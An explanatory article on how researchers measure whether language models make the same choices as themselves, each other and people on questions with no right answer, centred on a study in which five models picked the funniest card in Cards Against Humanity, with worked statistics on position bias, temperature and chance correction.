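# Do language models share a stable set of preferences? Self-consistency and agreement between models as tests

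## What do self-consistency and inter-model agreement test?

People often ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, questions that have no correct answer. They might ask which of two names suits a baby better, which sentence of an article matters most, or which joke is funniest. Researchers can put the same question to one model twice, or to several models, and count how often the answers match. A group of studies from 2025 and 2026 does this to test whether language models have stable preferences and whether different models share them.

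*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) gave five models thousands of rounds of *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players fill the blank in a black card's sentence with the funniest white card they hold. In an invented example, the black card reads "The wedding went well until the arrival of ____", and the ten white cards include a tax inspector, forty geese and a second groom. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game in which profanity is fine, listed the ten white cards by number and asked for the single funniest. It allowed only that card's number and text in reply. A person playing online for fun, not for a study, had already picked from the same ten cards.

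This is a subjective selection task, in which the chooser picks from a fixed set of options, the slate, and no answer is correct. Here the slate is the ten cards. The task is useful because it has no correct answer. If the question were 17 times 24, two models that both answer 408 would agree because 408 is right, and the match would reveal nothing about what either model favours. If both pick the geese, correctness can't explain the match. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026), in which eighteen models ranked the sentences of web documents by importance, makes the same distinction between its work and earlier research. The earlier studies compared models on multiple-choice tests, which could show whether models go wrong in the same way, whereas a task without right answers can show whether they favour the same things.

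### A choice is one draw from a distribution

Suppose the model picks the geese. Given exactly the same prompt a minute later, it may pick the tax inspector.

The reason lies in how a language model writes. It produces its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The conversion is

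p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a number that whoever runs the model can set. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token and a high one spreads it out.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, works through a toy example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. If each token stands for a card, the model picks the four cards with probabilities 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature raises the top card's probability to 0.869, and doubling it lowers that probability to 0.453. The order of the cards never changes, but the chance that two separate runs pick the same card, which is the sum of the squared probabilities, falls from about 76% at a temperature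 of 0.5 to 47% at 1 and 32% at 2. So the same ranking can look stable or unstable depending on the temperature, which has nothing to do with the cards. Fettach and colleagues ran all five of their models at a temperature of 0.8, and they note that another value might have produced different repeat rates.

In the card game, the number comes first in the reply, so the first one or two sampled tokens almost entirely determine the choice. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning is also sampled, so the probability that the model picks the geese is a sum over every line of reasoning it might produce, with each line's probability multiplied by the probability that it leads to the geese. With or without reasoning, the model's choice on a slate is a probability distribution over the ten cards, and any single answer is one draw from it.

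Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the top-scoring token, doesn't guarantee that it will repeat its answer. Companies that host models process many users' requests together in batches, and Hydari and Iqbal explain that a change in the batch can change the rounding in the arithmetic. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores highest, and all the text that follows can then differ. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), a study of repeated answers to multiple-choice questions, describes zero temperature as deterministic only in theory.

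The more serious drawback is that zero temperature hides the distribution, since a card with a 51% share wins every time, just as one with a 99% share does. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) found this in OpenAI models of the time. The researchers used number sequences that more than one rule could continue, asked for the next number in one prompt and the rule in another, and checked whether the two answers were consistent. At zero temperature, text-davinci-003's answers were consistent about 67% of the time, against 8.5% for a random choice among valid answers. Yet the model still gave weight to the other valid continuations, almost always ranking them above the invalid ones in its probabilities for the next number.

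A preference profile is the pattern of these distributions over many slates. One slate reveals little, because if a model picks the geese over the tax inspector nine times in ten, it might favor animals, absurdity, short cards, or the third option in the list. Comparing choices over many slates helps distinguish these causes. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of numbers and pairs of baby names. All five picked the larger number in 70% to 79% of comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 also picked the first name listed in 82% of comparisons, while the other four models did so in 51% to 57%. The leaning toward larger numbers concerns the options themselves, but the leaning toward the first name is a position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears, and few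 people would call it a preference about names. Researchers therefore show the same options in more than one order.

Researchers don't observe a whole profile directly. Fettach and colleagues had two answers per model for each of 4,947 slates, which is too few to learn much about a distribution over ten cards. But pairs of answers, averaged over thousands of slates, can show how concentrated a model's choices are and how much they overlap with another model's.

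### What each measure counts

A replicate is an independent run of the same model on the same slate, often with the options in a new order. Self-consistency is the rate at which two replicates of one model make the same choice. Inter-model agreement is the rate at which two different models make the same choice on the same slate. Human-model agreement is the rate at which a model makes the same choice as a person. Many papers call this "alignment", which usually means something much broader in AI safety.

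All of these rates should be compared with the rate expected by chance. In the card game, choosers who pick at random from ten cards match 10% of the time.

Human-model agreement also needs to be compared with human-human agreement, the rate at which two people make the same choice on the same slate, because people don't always agree with each other. Fettach and colleagues could not compute this rate because the card-game logs contain only one player's pick per round. People don't always agree with themselves either. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite a 1961 experiment by Rath, Resnick and Savage in which readers chose the sentences that best represented a text. Different readers chose different sentences, and the same readers chose differently when they repeated the task later.

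Self-consistency measures how concentrated a model's distributions of choices are, but not which options it favors. If one model splits its picks evenly between options A and B, and another splits evenly between C and D, each repeats its own pick half the time, but the two never agree with each other. If the second model instead splits evenly between A and B, its self-consistency is still 50%, but inter-model agreement rises from zero to 50% because the models now pick from the same options.

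The term "self-consistency" is better known for an unrelated use. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a decoding method that samples many lines of reasoning for the same problem (40 in the main experiments) and keeps the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. It works because different correct arguments tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. A majority vote over funny cards would also produce a winner, but no card is correct, and the vote would discard the spread of answers, which self-consistency as a measure records.

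### Four patterns and their first readings

Put the two measures together and four patterns are possible. Each invites an obvious reading, and each has at least one other possible cause.

| Self-consistency | Inter-model agreement | First reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The models share a profile | All of them follow one shallow cue, such as the length of the card |
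| High | Low | Each model has a profile of its own | Each has its own position bias, and the order of the options never changed |
| Low | Low | The models have no profile | The options are nearly equal, or a high temperature blurs a real ranking |
| Low | About as high as self-consistency | The models share one loose profile | All of them avoid the same few bad options and pick at random from the rest |

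In the last row, the two models agree with each other as often as each agrees with itself, because both split evenly between the geese and the groom. The same is true of any two models with identical distributions of choices. Agreement between models can even exceed one model's self-consistency. If one model always picks the geese and another picks the geese 60% of the time and the groom 40%, they agree on 60% of runs, while the second model repeats its own choice on only 52%. But over many independent runs, two models can't agree with each other more often than the more self-consistent one agrees with itself. A low figure for inter-model agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each model repeats its own choice.

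If models agree with each other as often as they agree with themselves, this suggests a shared profile only when both rates are well above chance. Models that all choose at random from ten cards match each other 10% of the time and themselves 10% of the time, even though they have no shared profile.

A preprint by Nakayashiki and Watanabe reports something close to the odd pattern. One of them operates the highlighting platform that supplied the human data. Their scale subtracts the overlap that sentence position and length would produce anyway, so zero means no agreement beyond that. GPT-5.4 scores 0.272 against a second run of itself, and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, score 0.289 against each other. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, score 0.203, about twice what the older GPT-4o scores against itself.

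These comparisons are a little looser than they sound. The first compares agreement between two Google models with the self-consistency of an OpenAI model, and the second uses GPT-4o, whose self-consistency is low and so easy to exceed. In a fairer comparison, GPT-5.4's agreement with Claude Opus 5 is about 75% of its agreement with itself, which is still a lot of overlap for two separately built systems.

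Real results rarely fit neatly into one row. For example, the five card-playing models repeated their own choices more often than they matched each other's, and matched each other's more often than they matched the human players'.

### Why the answer matters

Researchers and companies already use language models in place of people. Argyle and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model given a description of a person's background can reproduce how groups of similar people answer survey questions, and simulated respondents have since become common in research. If a model's self-consistency is low, some of the variety among its simulated respondents comes from random sampling and would shrink or grow with the temperature. If inter-model agreement is high, adding more models provides less variety than their number suggests. Nakayashiki and Watanabe conclude from their own results that several models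 are not equivalent to several populations.

AI developers use models to rate the outputs of other models, and some of those ratings feed back into training. If a judge sometimes reverses its verdict on a second run, averaging over many runs fixes the problem, but averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias. Adding judges from other companies helps only where their biases differ, so inter-model agreement helps show whether a panel of five is much better than a single judge. On a question with no right answer, five models might agree because they share a quirk, whereas agreement among human experts is usually treated as a sign of reliability.

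Agreement between models may also narrow what people are offered. Blumer and colleagues note that expecting parents increasingly ask language models about names, and all five models in their study leaned toward names that were more common among babies born in 2020. A couple who consulted three assistants for a range of opinions could well be steered the same way by all of them, and so could other couples. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the quality of their decisions as a group can fall even if the algorithm is more accurate than each of them was alone. In hiring or lending, the extra accuracy is at least some compensation, but there is no obvious equivalent for names and jokes.

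## How are the two kinds of agreement calculated?

Self-consistency and inter-model agreement come from the same arithmetic. Suppose that on one slate a model picks option k with probability q_k. Two independent replicates both pick option k with probability q_k × q_k, and adding this up over all the options gives the chance that they match:

self-consistency = Σ_k q_k²

If another model picks option k with probability r_k, the chance that one run of each model matches is

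inter-model agreement = Σ_k q_k r_k

Suppose Model Q picks from a slate of three cards with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and Model R picks from the same slate with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Q's self-consistency is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, and R's is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Their agreement is 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.49. R therefore matches Q more often than it matches itself, because Q is more likely than R to pick the card that both pick most often.

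Some algebra connects the three numbers:

Σ_k q_k r_k = ½ (Σ_k q_k² + Σ_k r_k²) − ½ Σ_k (q_k − r_k)²

In the example, the two self-consistency rates average 0.50, and the last term subtracts 0.01. Because the last term can only lower the total, inter-model agreement never exceeds the average of the two models' self-consistency rates, and equals it only when the two distributions are identical. This is true for every slate, so it is also true for averages over thousands of slates, apart from sampling error.

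Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used the same sum to compare models on multiple-choice tests. They took the probabilities directly from the models' outputs, which avoids repeated runs when those probabilities are available. They also explain why comparing only the top answers is misleading. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the models have different top answers even though their probabilities are almost identical. Models that give 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.51 and 0.49, have the same top answer despite very different probabilities.

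Inter-model agreement alone can't distinguish these cases either, since it is about 50% for the near-identical pair and 51% for the very different pair. Comparing agreement with self-consistency does distinguish them. The near-identical models each match themselves 50% of the time, so their agreement of 50% is as high as it could be. The other two match themselves 98% and 50% of the time, and their agreement of 51% is well below the average of 74%.

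### Pairs, unanimity and the commonest answer

Researchers don't always report repeatability as pairwise agreement. Some report unanimity, the share of slates on which every run gives the same answer. Others report the modal share, the fraction of runs that give the commonest answer. The same behavior produces very different numbers:

| Probabilities of the two options | Pairwise agreement | Unanimity over 3 runs | Unanimity over 10 runs | Modal share |
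|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.50 |

A headline could describe the chooser in the middle row as 70% consistent or 37% consistent, and both would be accurate.

Unanimity is harder to reach with every extra run. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models, all now old, ten times each on eight sets of test questions. GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times on only 50% of the college mathematics questions. A model that gave its usual answer 93% of the time on every question would produce about the same figure, but its pairwise agreement would be about 87%.

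With two options and three runs, the unanimity rate determines pairwise agreement exactly. The runs either all match or split two to one, and a two-to-one split has one matching pair out of three. If U is the unanimity rate, pairwise agreement is (1 + 2U) / 3. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) had five models make two-option choices about the meanings of invented Italian-looking words, three times per item. GPT-4o was unanimous on 32% to 60% of items, depending on the experiment and the prompt, which converts to pairwise agreement of 55% to 73%. Coin flips would give 25% unanimity and 50% pairwise agreement, so GPT-4o's lowest result was close to random.

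The modal share has a different problem, which is that a small number of runs inflates it. With three runs and two options, one answer must appear at least twice, so the modal share can't fall below 67%. A chooser whose true modal share is 0.70 will have an average measured share of 0.79 over three runs. Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias as long as each run is compared only with other runs. If five runs produce three picks of the geese and two of the tax inspector, four of the ten pairs match, which gives 0.40. Squaring the observed shares instead gives 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, which is too high because it counts each run as matching itself.

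### Why researchers reshuffle the options

A chooser that ignores the cards and always takes the third of ten would match itself every time, scoring 1.0, if both replicates listed the cards in the same order. If the cards were shuffled separately for each replicate, the same card would be third in both only one time in ten, so the score would drop to 0.1, the chance level.

Real models are less extreme. Suppose a model takes the third card on a random fifth of its runs and its favorite card on the rest. Over fresh shuffles, it picks its favorite with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, and each of the other nine cards with probability 0.02. Its self-consistency is 0.82² + 9 × 0.02², or about 0.68. A modest position bias lowers its score by almost a third, even though its favorite never changes.

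The score also depends on whether the bias appears on some runs or on some slates. A model might have a firm favorite on four slates in five and always pick the third card on the fifth. It scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 with fresh shuffles and 1.0 with a fixed order. The model that takes the third card on random runs scores 0.71 with a fixed order, barely more than its 0.68 with shuffles. Running some replicates in the same order and others in a new order can therefore help show where inconsistency comes from.

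Card order also affects agreement between models. Two models that always take the third card agree every time if they see the same order, even without a shared taste in jokes. Fettach and colleagues avoided this in their card game by comparing one model's answer under the first shuffle with the other model's answer under the second, then doing the reverse and averaging the two rates. This stops a shared position bias from raising agreement and different biases from lowering it. The second effect matters here because DeepSeek-V3.2 leaned toward the third card and Grok 4 toward the last.

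When there are only two options, researchers often swap them instead of shuffling them at random. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) did this in *Safer or Luckier?*, which tested language models as judges of which of two replies was safer. A model that always picks the first option scores 0% for self-consistency when the options are swapped, but 50% when they are shuffled at random. A rate below 50% with two options is therefore a sign of position bias.

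### Correcting for chance

If a slate has K options and at least one of the two choosers picks uniformly at random, they match with probability 1/K, whatever the other one does. A rate of 0.54 is therefore more impressive with ten options than with three. One way to put the two on the same scale is to divide the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance:

(agreement − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

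Correcting for chance lowers an agreement of 0.54 to 0.31 when there are three options and to 0.49 when there are ten. When each chooser picks several options, researchers usually count how many picks they share. Two people who each mark 14 of 70 sentences at random will share 2.8 on average, so chance agreement is 20% of what each marked.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between human raters, has the same form but replaces 1/K with an expected agreement that depends on how often each rater uses each category. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025), a study of whether models answer alike in different languages, includes a small example with six items and the categories 0, 1 and 2. One rater answers 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1 and the other answers 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 0. They agree on five items of six. The raters use category 0 three and four times, category 1 twice and once, and category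 2 once each, so their expected agreement is (3 × 4 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 36 = 15/36. Kappa is

(5/6 − 15/36) / (1 − 15/36) = 15/21 ≈ 0.71

Kappa suits tasks where the categories stay the same, such as labeling reviews as positive or negative. It works poorly for a card game where "option 3" is a tax inspector on one slate and forty geese on the next, because the rate at which a model picks option 3 mostly measures its position bias. Goel and colleagues point out the same difficulty for multiple-choice tests, where the options can be reordered. They solve it by calculating expected agreement from the probability each model gives to the correct answer, but that isn't possible in the card game, which has no correct answers.

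Neither 1/K nor kappa corrects for a shared preference for long options, because shuffling the options doesn't change their length. In their sentence-ranking study, Nakayashiki and Watanabe correct for this by replacing each chosen sentence with a random one of similar position and length, calculating how much the replacements would overlap, and subtracting that from the real overlap to get the excess agreement. Matching on length is necessary because controlling for position alone gave false positives in 20% to 36% of tests on data with no real effect, according to *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026). Excess agreement isn't rescaled as kappa is, so a value of 0.27 means something different on each measure.

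### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for replicates. Anthropic warns in its software documentation that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". One reason is that rounding can differ with the size of the batch in which a request is processed. Hydari and Iqbal cite Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, for the finding that the calculation usually repeats exactly for a given batch, but the size of the batch varies with how many other users are sending requests.

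Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close to a tie two tokens must be for the rounding to matter. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, through 32,640 next-token decisions, first alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 of them, while nothing changed when they ran the model alone twice. All 62 changes were among the 1,405 decisions where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. If those two tokens held all the probability, a gap of 0.05 would mean a split of about 51.2% to 48.8%.

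The threshold depends on how precisely the hardware stores numbers. In a separate comparison of formats, the same model had 320 changes in bfloat16, a common format that keeps fewer digits, and none in a 32-bit format. Small changes also build up over a long reply. When a small model solved school mathematics problems in bfloat16, 53.8% of its full answers differed in at least one place depending on whether it ran them alone or in a batch. A model that reasons at length before choosing a card has many more chances to diverge than one that replies with a number.

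The effect can be small for short verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reran eleven judge models at temperature zero and found that between 0% and 5.7% of verdicts changed. They argue that the changes occurred when the judge rated two replies almost equally, which fits the evidence on near-ties.

Rounding is probably not the main cause of the inconsistency that Chen and colleagues found. They also used temperature zero where they could, yet GPT-4o was unanimous on as few as 32% of items. Minerva-7B, which they ran on their own machine and which always took the top-scoring token, was unanimous on only 49% to 58%, although it should have been close to 100% given identical prompts. Invalid replies could account for some of the gap, or something in the prompts may have changed between runs.

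Researchers can't control the temperature of some newer models. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times per task partly because the model's temperature could not be set. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

Researchers who run a model on their own hardware can make its output fully repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that does this but runs about 34% slower. It works even above temperature zero if the user fixes the seed, the number that starts the random draws. Repeatability is useful for reproducing a study, but measuring self-consistency requires a different seed for each run, because runs with the same prompt and seed would match every time, whatever the model's probabilities.

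### How many replicates, and what to count as the sample

Two replicates per slate are enough to estimate average self-consistency over many slates. Whether the two replicates match is a very rough but unbiased estimate of self-consistency on that slate, and the errors average out across slates. With about 5,000 slates, as in the card game, and an average self-consistency of 60%, the 95% interval is about ±1.4 percentage points.

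Even three runs on a single slate can suggest the wrong preference. A model that picks the geese with probability 0.7 and the tax inspector with probability 0.3 will pick the tax inspector at least twice in three runs about 22% of the time. Estimating that 0.7 to within 0.1 takes about 80 runs, and to within 0.05 about 320.

In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) suggests between 5 and 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary. Alternatively, researchers can set a target width for the interval in advance and sample until they reach it. Lin also recommends using a separate session for each run, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and checking that no software between the researcher and the model is returning stored replies, which would look like perfect self-consistency.

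Running a model more times on each slate doesn't make up for having too few slates. Suppose a researcher runs a model 100 times on each of 20 slates. Each slate has 4,950 pairs of runs, for a total of 99,000. If the average self-consistency is 60% and the researcher treats every pair as an independent observation, the 95% interval is about ±0.3 points. But the pairs on a slate aren't independent, because they share the same options and many of the same runs. If self-consistency varies between slates with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible when some slates have an obvious winner and others don't, the real interval is about ±11 points.

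Lin calls this mistake pseudoreplication. One common remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The researcher draws slates at random with replacement, keeps all of each slate's runs, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages is the interval. To compare self-consistency with agreement between models, the researcher calculates both on the same redrawn slates each time, so that an unusually easy set of slates affects both.

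Sometimes the slates themselves come in groups. Nakayashiki and Watanabe redraw whole websites instead of individual documents, because their 120 documents include up to three from the same website and pages from one site may share a style. In one of their comparisons, 50 pairs of readers came from only 11 documents on 8 sites.

Pairs of models overlap in the same way. Five models make ten pairs, but each model appears in four of them, so one unusual model can shift four of the ten results. Redrawing slates shows how far the result might change with new jokes or documents, but not with a different set of models.

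## What happened when five models picked the funniest card?

In a preprint from April 2026, Fettach and colleagues took the rounds for their card game from the Cards Against Humanity Lab website, where people had played them. They removed rounds that the player skipped, finished in under 10 seconds or spent more than two minutes on. They then sampled 4,947 of the remaining 107,562 at random.

Between January and March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 each received every round twice, with a fresh shuffle each time. The temperature was 0.8, and the prompt included no examples and didn't ask for reasoning. If the black card had two blanks, the model filled only one.

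Each model therefore had 9,894 chances to answer. GPT-5.2, Claude and DeepSeek gave a usable answer every time and Grok failed twice, but Gemini failed 280 times, probably because its content filters reacted to offensive cards. The researchers excluded these cases for all five models, which left 9,612. This probably removed some of the most offensive slates, but the excluded cases were less than 3% of the total, so leaving them out can't have changed the averages much.

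### Models matched each other more often than they matched players

| Comparison | How often the picks matched |
|---|---|
| A model and its own second run | 49.5% to 63.3% |
| Two different models | 21.4% to 44.9% |
| A model and the player | 13% to 18% |
| A rule that picks the most popular card, and the player | 19.1% |
| Boosted trees trained on players' choices, and the player | 19.8% |
| A random pick and the player | 10% |

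Grok repeated its own choices most often and GPT-5.2 least often. Claude matched the players most often, followed by Grok and Gemini. DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 matched them least often.

Two models' agreement rate can't exceed the average of their self-consistency rates, which falls between 49.5% and 61.6%, depending on the pair. After correcting for chance, the closest pair reached at least 68% of its limit, while the most distant pair reached at most 29%. Some of these models' preferences overlap a lot, but the five don't share a single preference profile.

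Fettach and colleagues conclude that models agree with each other substantially more than they agree with people. This is clearly true of the closest pair, but the most distant pair matched on only 21.4% of rounds, about three percentage points more often than Claude matched the players.

### How well position and topic predict the picks

To test for position bias, the researchers counted how often each model picked each of the ten positions and used a chi-square test to compare the counts with an even spread. A model with no position bias would score above about 28 less than once in a thousand times. The five models scored between 282 and 1,851, so all of them had some position bias.

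These scores grow with the number of picks, though, and nearly 10,000 picks can make a small bias look enormous. The same scores also show how large the bias could be. If a model made n picks and scored χ², its most popular position can have a share of at most

0.1 + 0.3 × √(χ² / n)

because the share is largest when the other nine positions split the remaining picks evenly. For DeepSeek, which leaned toward the third card, the limit is about 23%. For Gemini it is only 15%.

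The researchers also had Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight language model, label each white card with topics from a list of fifteen, and they checked some of the labels by hand. Gemini, DeepSeek, Claude and Grok picked bodily humor more often than players did (31% to 40% of picks, against 21%), and sexual humor too (29% to 38%, against 24%). GPT-5.2 picked bodily humor 24% of the time and sexual humor 15%, and it picked cards about miscellaneous objects more often than the players or the other models did. All five models picked fewer cards about politics and society than players did (6% to 8%, against 14%), and fewer about identity (3% to 5%, against 10%).

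The prompt may have encouraged the crude picks, since it allowed the models to use profanity and be politically incorrect. But that wouldn't explain why GPT-5.2 picked fewer sexual cards than the players did.

The researchers fitted a simple statistical model, called a surrogate, to each language model's picks to measure how well position and topic predict them. The surrogate scores each card by adding a weight for the card's position to weights for its topics, then converts the ten scores into probabilities. It does not use the black card. The researchers fitted each surrogate on 80% of the rounds and counted how often the card it rated most probable was the language model's pick in the other 20%.

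| Model | Chi-square score | Largest possible share for one position | Surrogate's accuracy | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 356 | 16% | 17.1% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 282 | 15% | 33.9% | 59.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 678 | 18% | 24.4% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,851 | 23% | 35.1% | 49.5% to 59.8% |
| Grok 4 | 658 | 18% | 36.1% | 63.3% |

A surrogate given only the positions could do no better than the figures in the third column. Topics must therefore account for much of the surrogate's success with Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, while position alone could account for nearly all of its success with GPT-5.2.

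An accuracy of 36% is best judged against the model's self-consistency. Grok matched its own earlier pick only 63.3% of the time, so even a perfect copy of Grok facing a new shuffle would match it only about 63% of the time. The surrogate closed about 49% of the gap between chance and self-consistency for Grok, 48% for Gemini, 29% for Claude and 18% for GPT-5.2.

The surrogate's accuracy can exceed a model's self-consistency, although Fettach and colleagues call self-consistency an upper bound. A model that picks one card 70% of the time and another 30% makes the same pick twice in a row 58% of the time, but a surrogate that always predicts the more frequent pick is right 70% of the time. The surrogate's input also includes the order of the cards, so it could predict every pick of a model that always took the third card, even though that model's self-consistency would be low.

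### Does position bias explain the agreement between models?

According to Fettach and colleagues, position bias and topic preferences together explain a substantial share of the agreement between models. Their surrogates don't test this directly, because each one predicts the picks of a single model. Position bias is also a less likely cause because their formula for agreement compares picks that two models made under different shuffles.

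Suppose two models would agree on 45% of rounds if they judged only the content of the cards, but each of them picks purely by position on 10% of its runs. Both judge by content on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of rounds. On the other 19%, at least one of the picks has nothing to do with the cards, so the two match only 10% of the time. Their overall agreement is

0.81 × 0.45 + 0.19 × 0.10 ≈ 0.38

Position bias lowered the models' agreement from 45% to 38%. It may make no difference if it only breaks ties between equally good cards, but it shouldn't push agreement further above chance. This is an inference from the published formula, and the researchers didn't test it.

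The remaining explanation, topic preference, fits the results fairly well, because the four models with similar topic preferences also tended to agree with each other more.

Topics probably don't explain all of the agreement, though. The closest pair of models picked the same card in 44.9% of rounds, while the most accurate surrogate was right only 36.1% of the time. If those two models chose only by position and the fifteen topics, neither model's picks could predict the other's better than a well-fitted surrogate could, because the surrogate already gives the best prediction possible from that information. So unless the surrogates fit badly, the two models share some tendency that the topic labels don't capture. For example, both might favor short cards, or they might judge similarly which card suits the black one.

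### Why did a simple rule match players better than the models did?

The popularity rule picks whichever white card won most often in 84,110 other rounds, without using the black card. It matched the players more often than any of the five language models did. Boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, also used the text of both cards and the topic labels, but this raised the match rate by less than one percentage point.

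*Cards Against AI* (Ofer and Shahaf, 2022) had already found this in about 299,000 earlier games from the same website. Its popularity rule was right 20.7% of the time, and its boosted trees were right 20.4% of the time with or without the black card as input. Short, crude cards tended to win whatever the black card was, while "The significance of eyes in King Lear" won less than 2% of the time.

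The comparison somewhat favors the simple predictors, which learned from tens of thousands of players' choices. The language models' prompts included none of these choices and asked for the funniest card, not the card a player would pick. When Ofer and Shahaf tested their trees on white cards that were missing from the training data, accuracy fell to 14.6%, which is within the range of the five language models. This second comparison is rough because the games were different, but it suggests that much of the popularity rule's advantage comes from data on how often players picked each card.

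Players have position biases too. They tended to favor cards near the center of the screen, and adding the display order raised the trees' accuracy from 20.4% to 21.1%. A model that sees the cards in a new order can't reproduce those biases.

The models could also have matched one group of players closely despite a low average. Fettach and colleagues checked this for 824 players whose rounds they could identify, using survey answers about gender, race, politics and other characteristics. They found no sign of large differences between groups, although the sample was too small to detect subtle ones.

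Each model matched the players about equally often in both replicates, but this doesn't support the paper's further claim that the low rates reflect a real limitation and not instability. A model that picked at random would match the players about 10% of the time in both replicates, even though its individual picks kept changing.

A bigger problem is that each round had only one player, so these rates can't be compared with agreement between humans. The study also used only two replicates at a single temperature.

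### Cartoon captions and other jokes

Earlier work on humor mostly used the *New Yorker* caption contest, in which readers send in thousands of captions for a cartoon and other readers rate them. Researchers show a model two captions and ask which one people preferred, so a random guess is right half the time. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) set up one of the main versions of this test. In its updated results, GPT-4 picked the crowd's favorite 73.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% for three people. On captions chosen by the magazine's editors, a version of GPT-3 with extra training scored 69.8% and the people 64.6%. The researchers warn that the human score isn't an upper limit, because tastes vary.

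Training on people's choices helps a lot. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, asked models to tell a top-ten caption from one ranked around 1,000th. With prompting alone, five models scored between 52% and 69%. Telling GPT-4o to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a lawyer or a literature student, added at most three points. After training on 5,580 pairs from the contest, GPT-4o reached 82.4%, while five human experts averaged 78%. On closer pairs, the trained model fell to 63.2% and the experts to 61.6%.

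Later results are similar. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, trained an open-weight model on step-by-step analyses of cartoons and rewarded it for picking the crowd's favorite caption. The trained model scored 76.1% on caption ranking. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) reports that, in a humor competition, predictors trained on people's choices between jokes beat a language model that was simply asked which joke was better.

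These percentages are much higher than the 13% to 18% in the card game, but the tasks are very different. A caption pair has two options instead of ten, and the target is the average taste of a crowd, which smooths out individual quirks. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for language models, includes a task slightly more like the card game. GPT-4 Turbo was already right on about 70% of pairs, so in this harder version the model has to pick the funniest caption from a group with one top-ten caption and several from around 1,000th place.

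Small groups of people often disagree about jokes too. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and agreed on 31.7% of them. A language model acting as judge matched the human consensus on 58.3%.

Models and people may disagree partly because their ratings favor different qualities. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) compares human and model ratings of answers in oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players improvise funny replies to a prompt. People's ratings of funniness correlated most strongly with empathy, while the models' ratings correlated most strongly with novelty. The models also rated answers written by language models about as highly as the best human answers, while people rated those answers below middling human ones.

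Models can also have stable preferences that conflict. Winter and Lakhany (2026), in *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 pairs of white cards from the family edition. They tried both orders of each pair and reran the pairs on which the two models disagreed until no more dropped out. On the remaining 244 pairs, GPT-4o kept picking one card and Claude Opus 4.5 kept picking the other.

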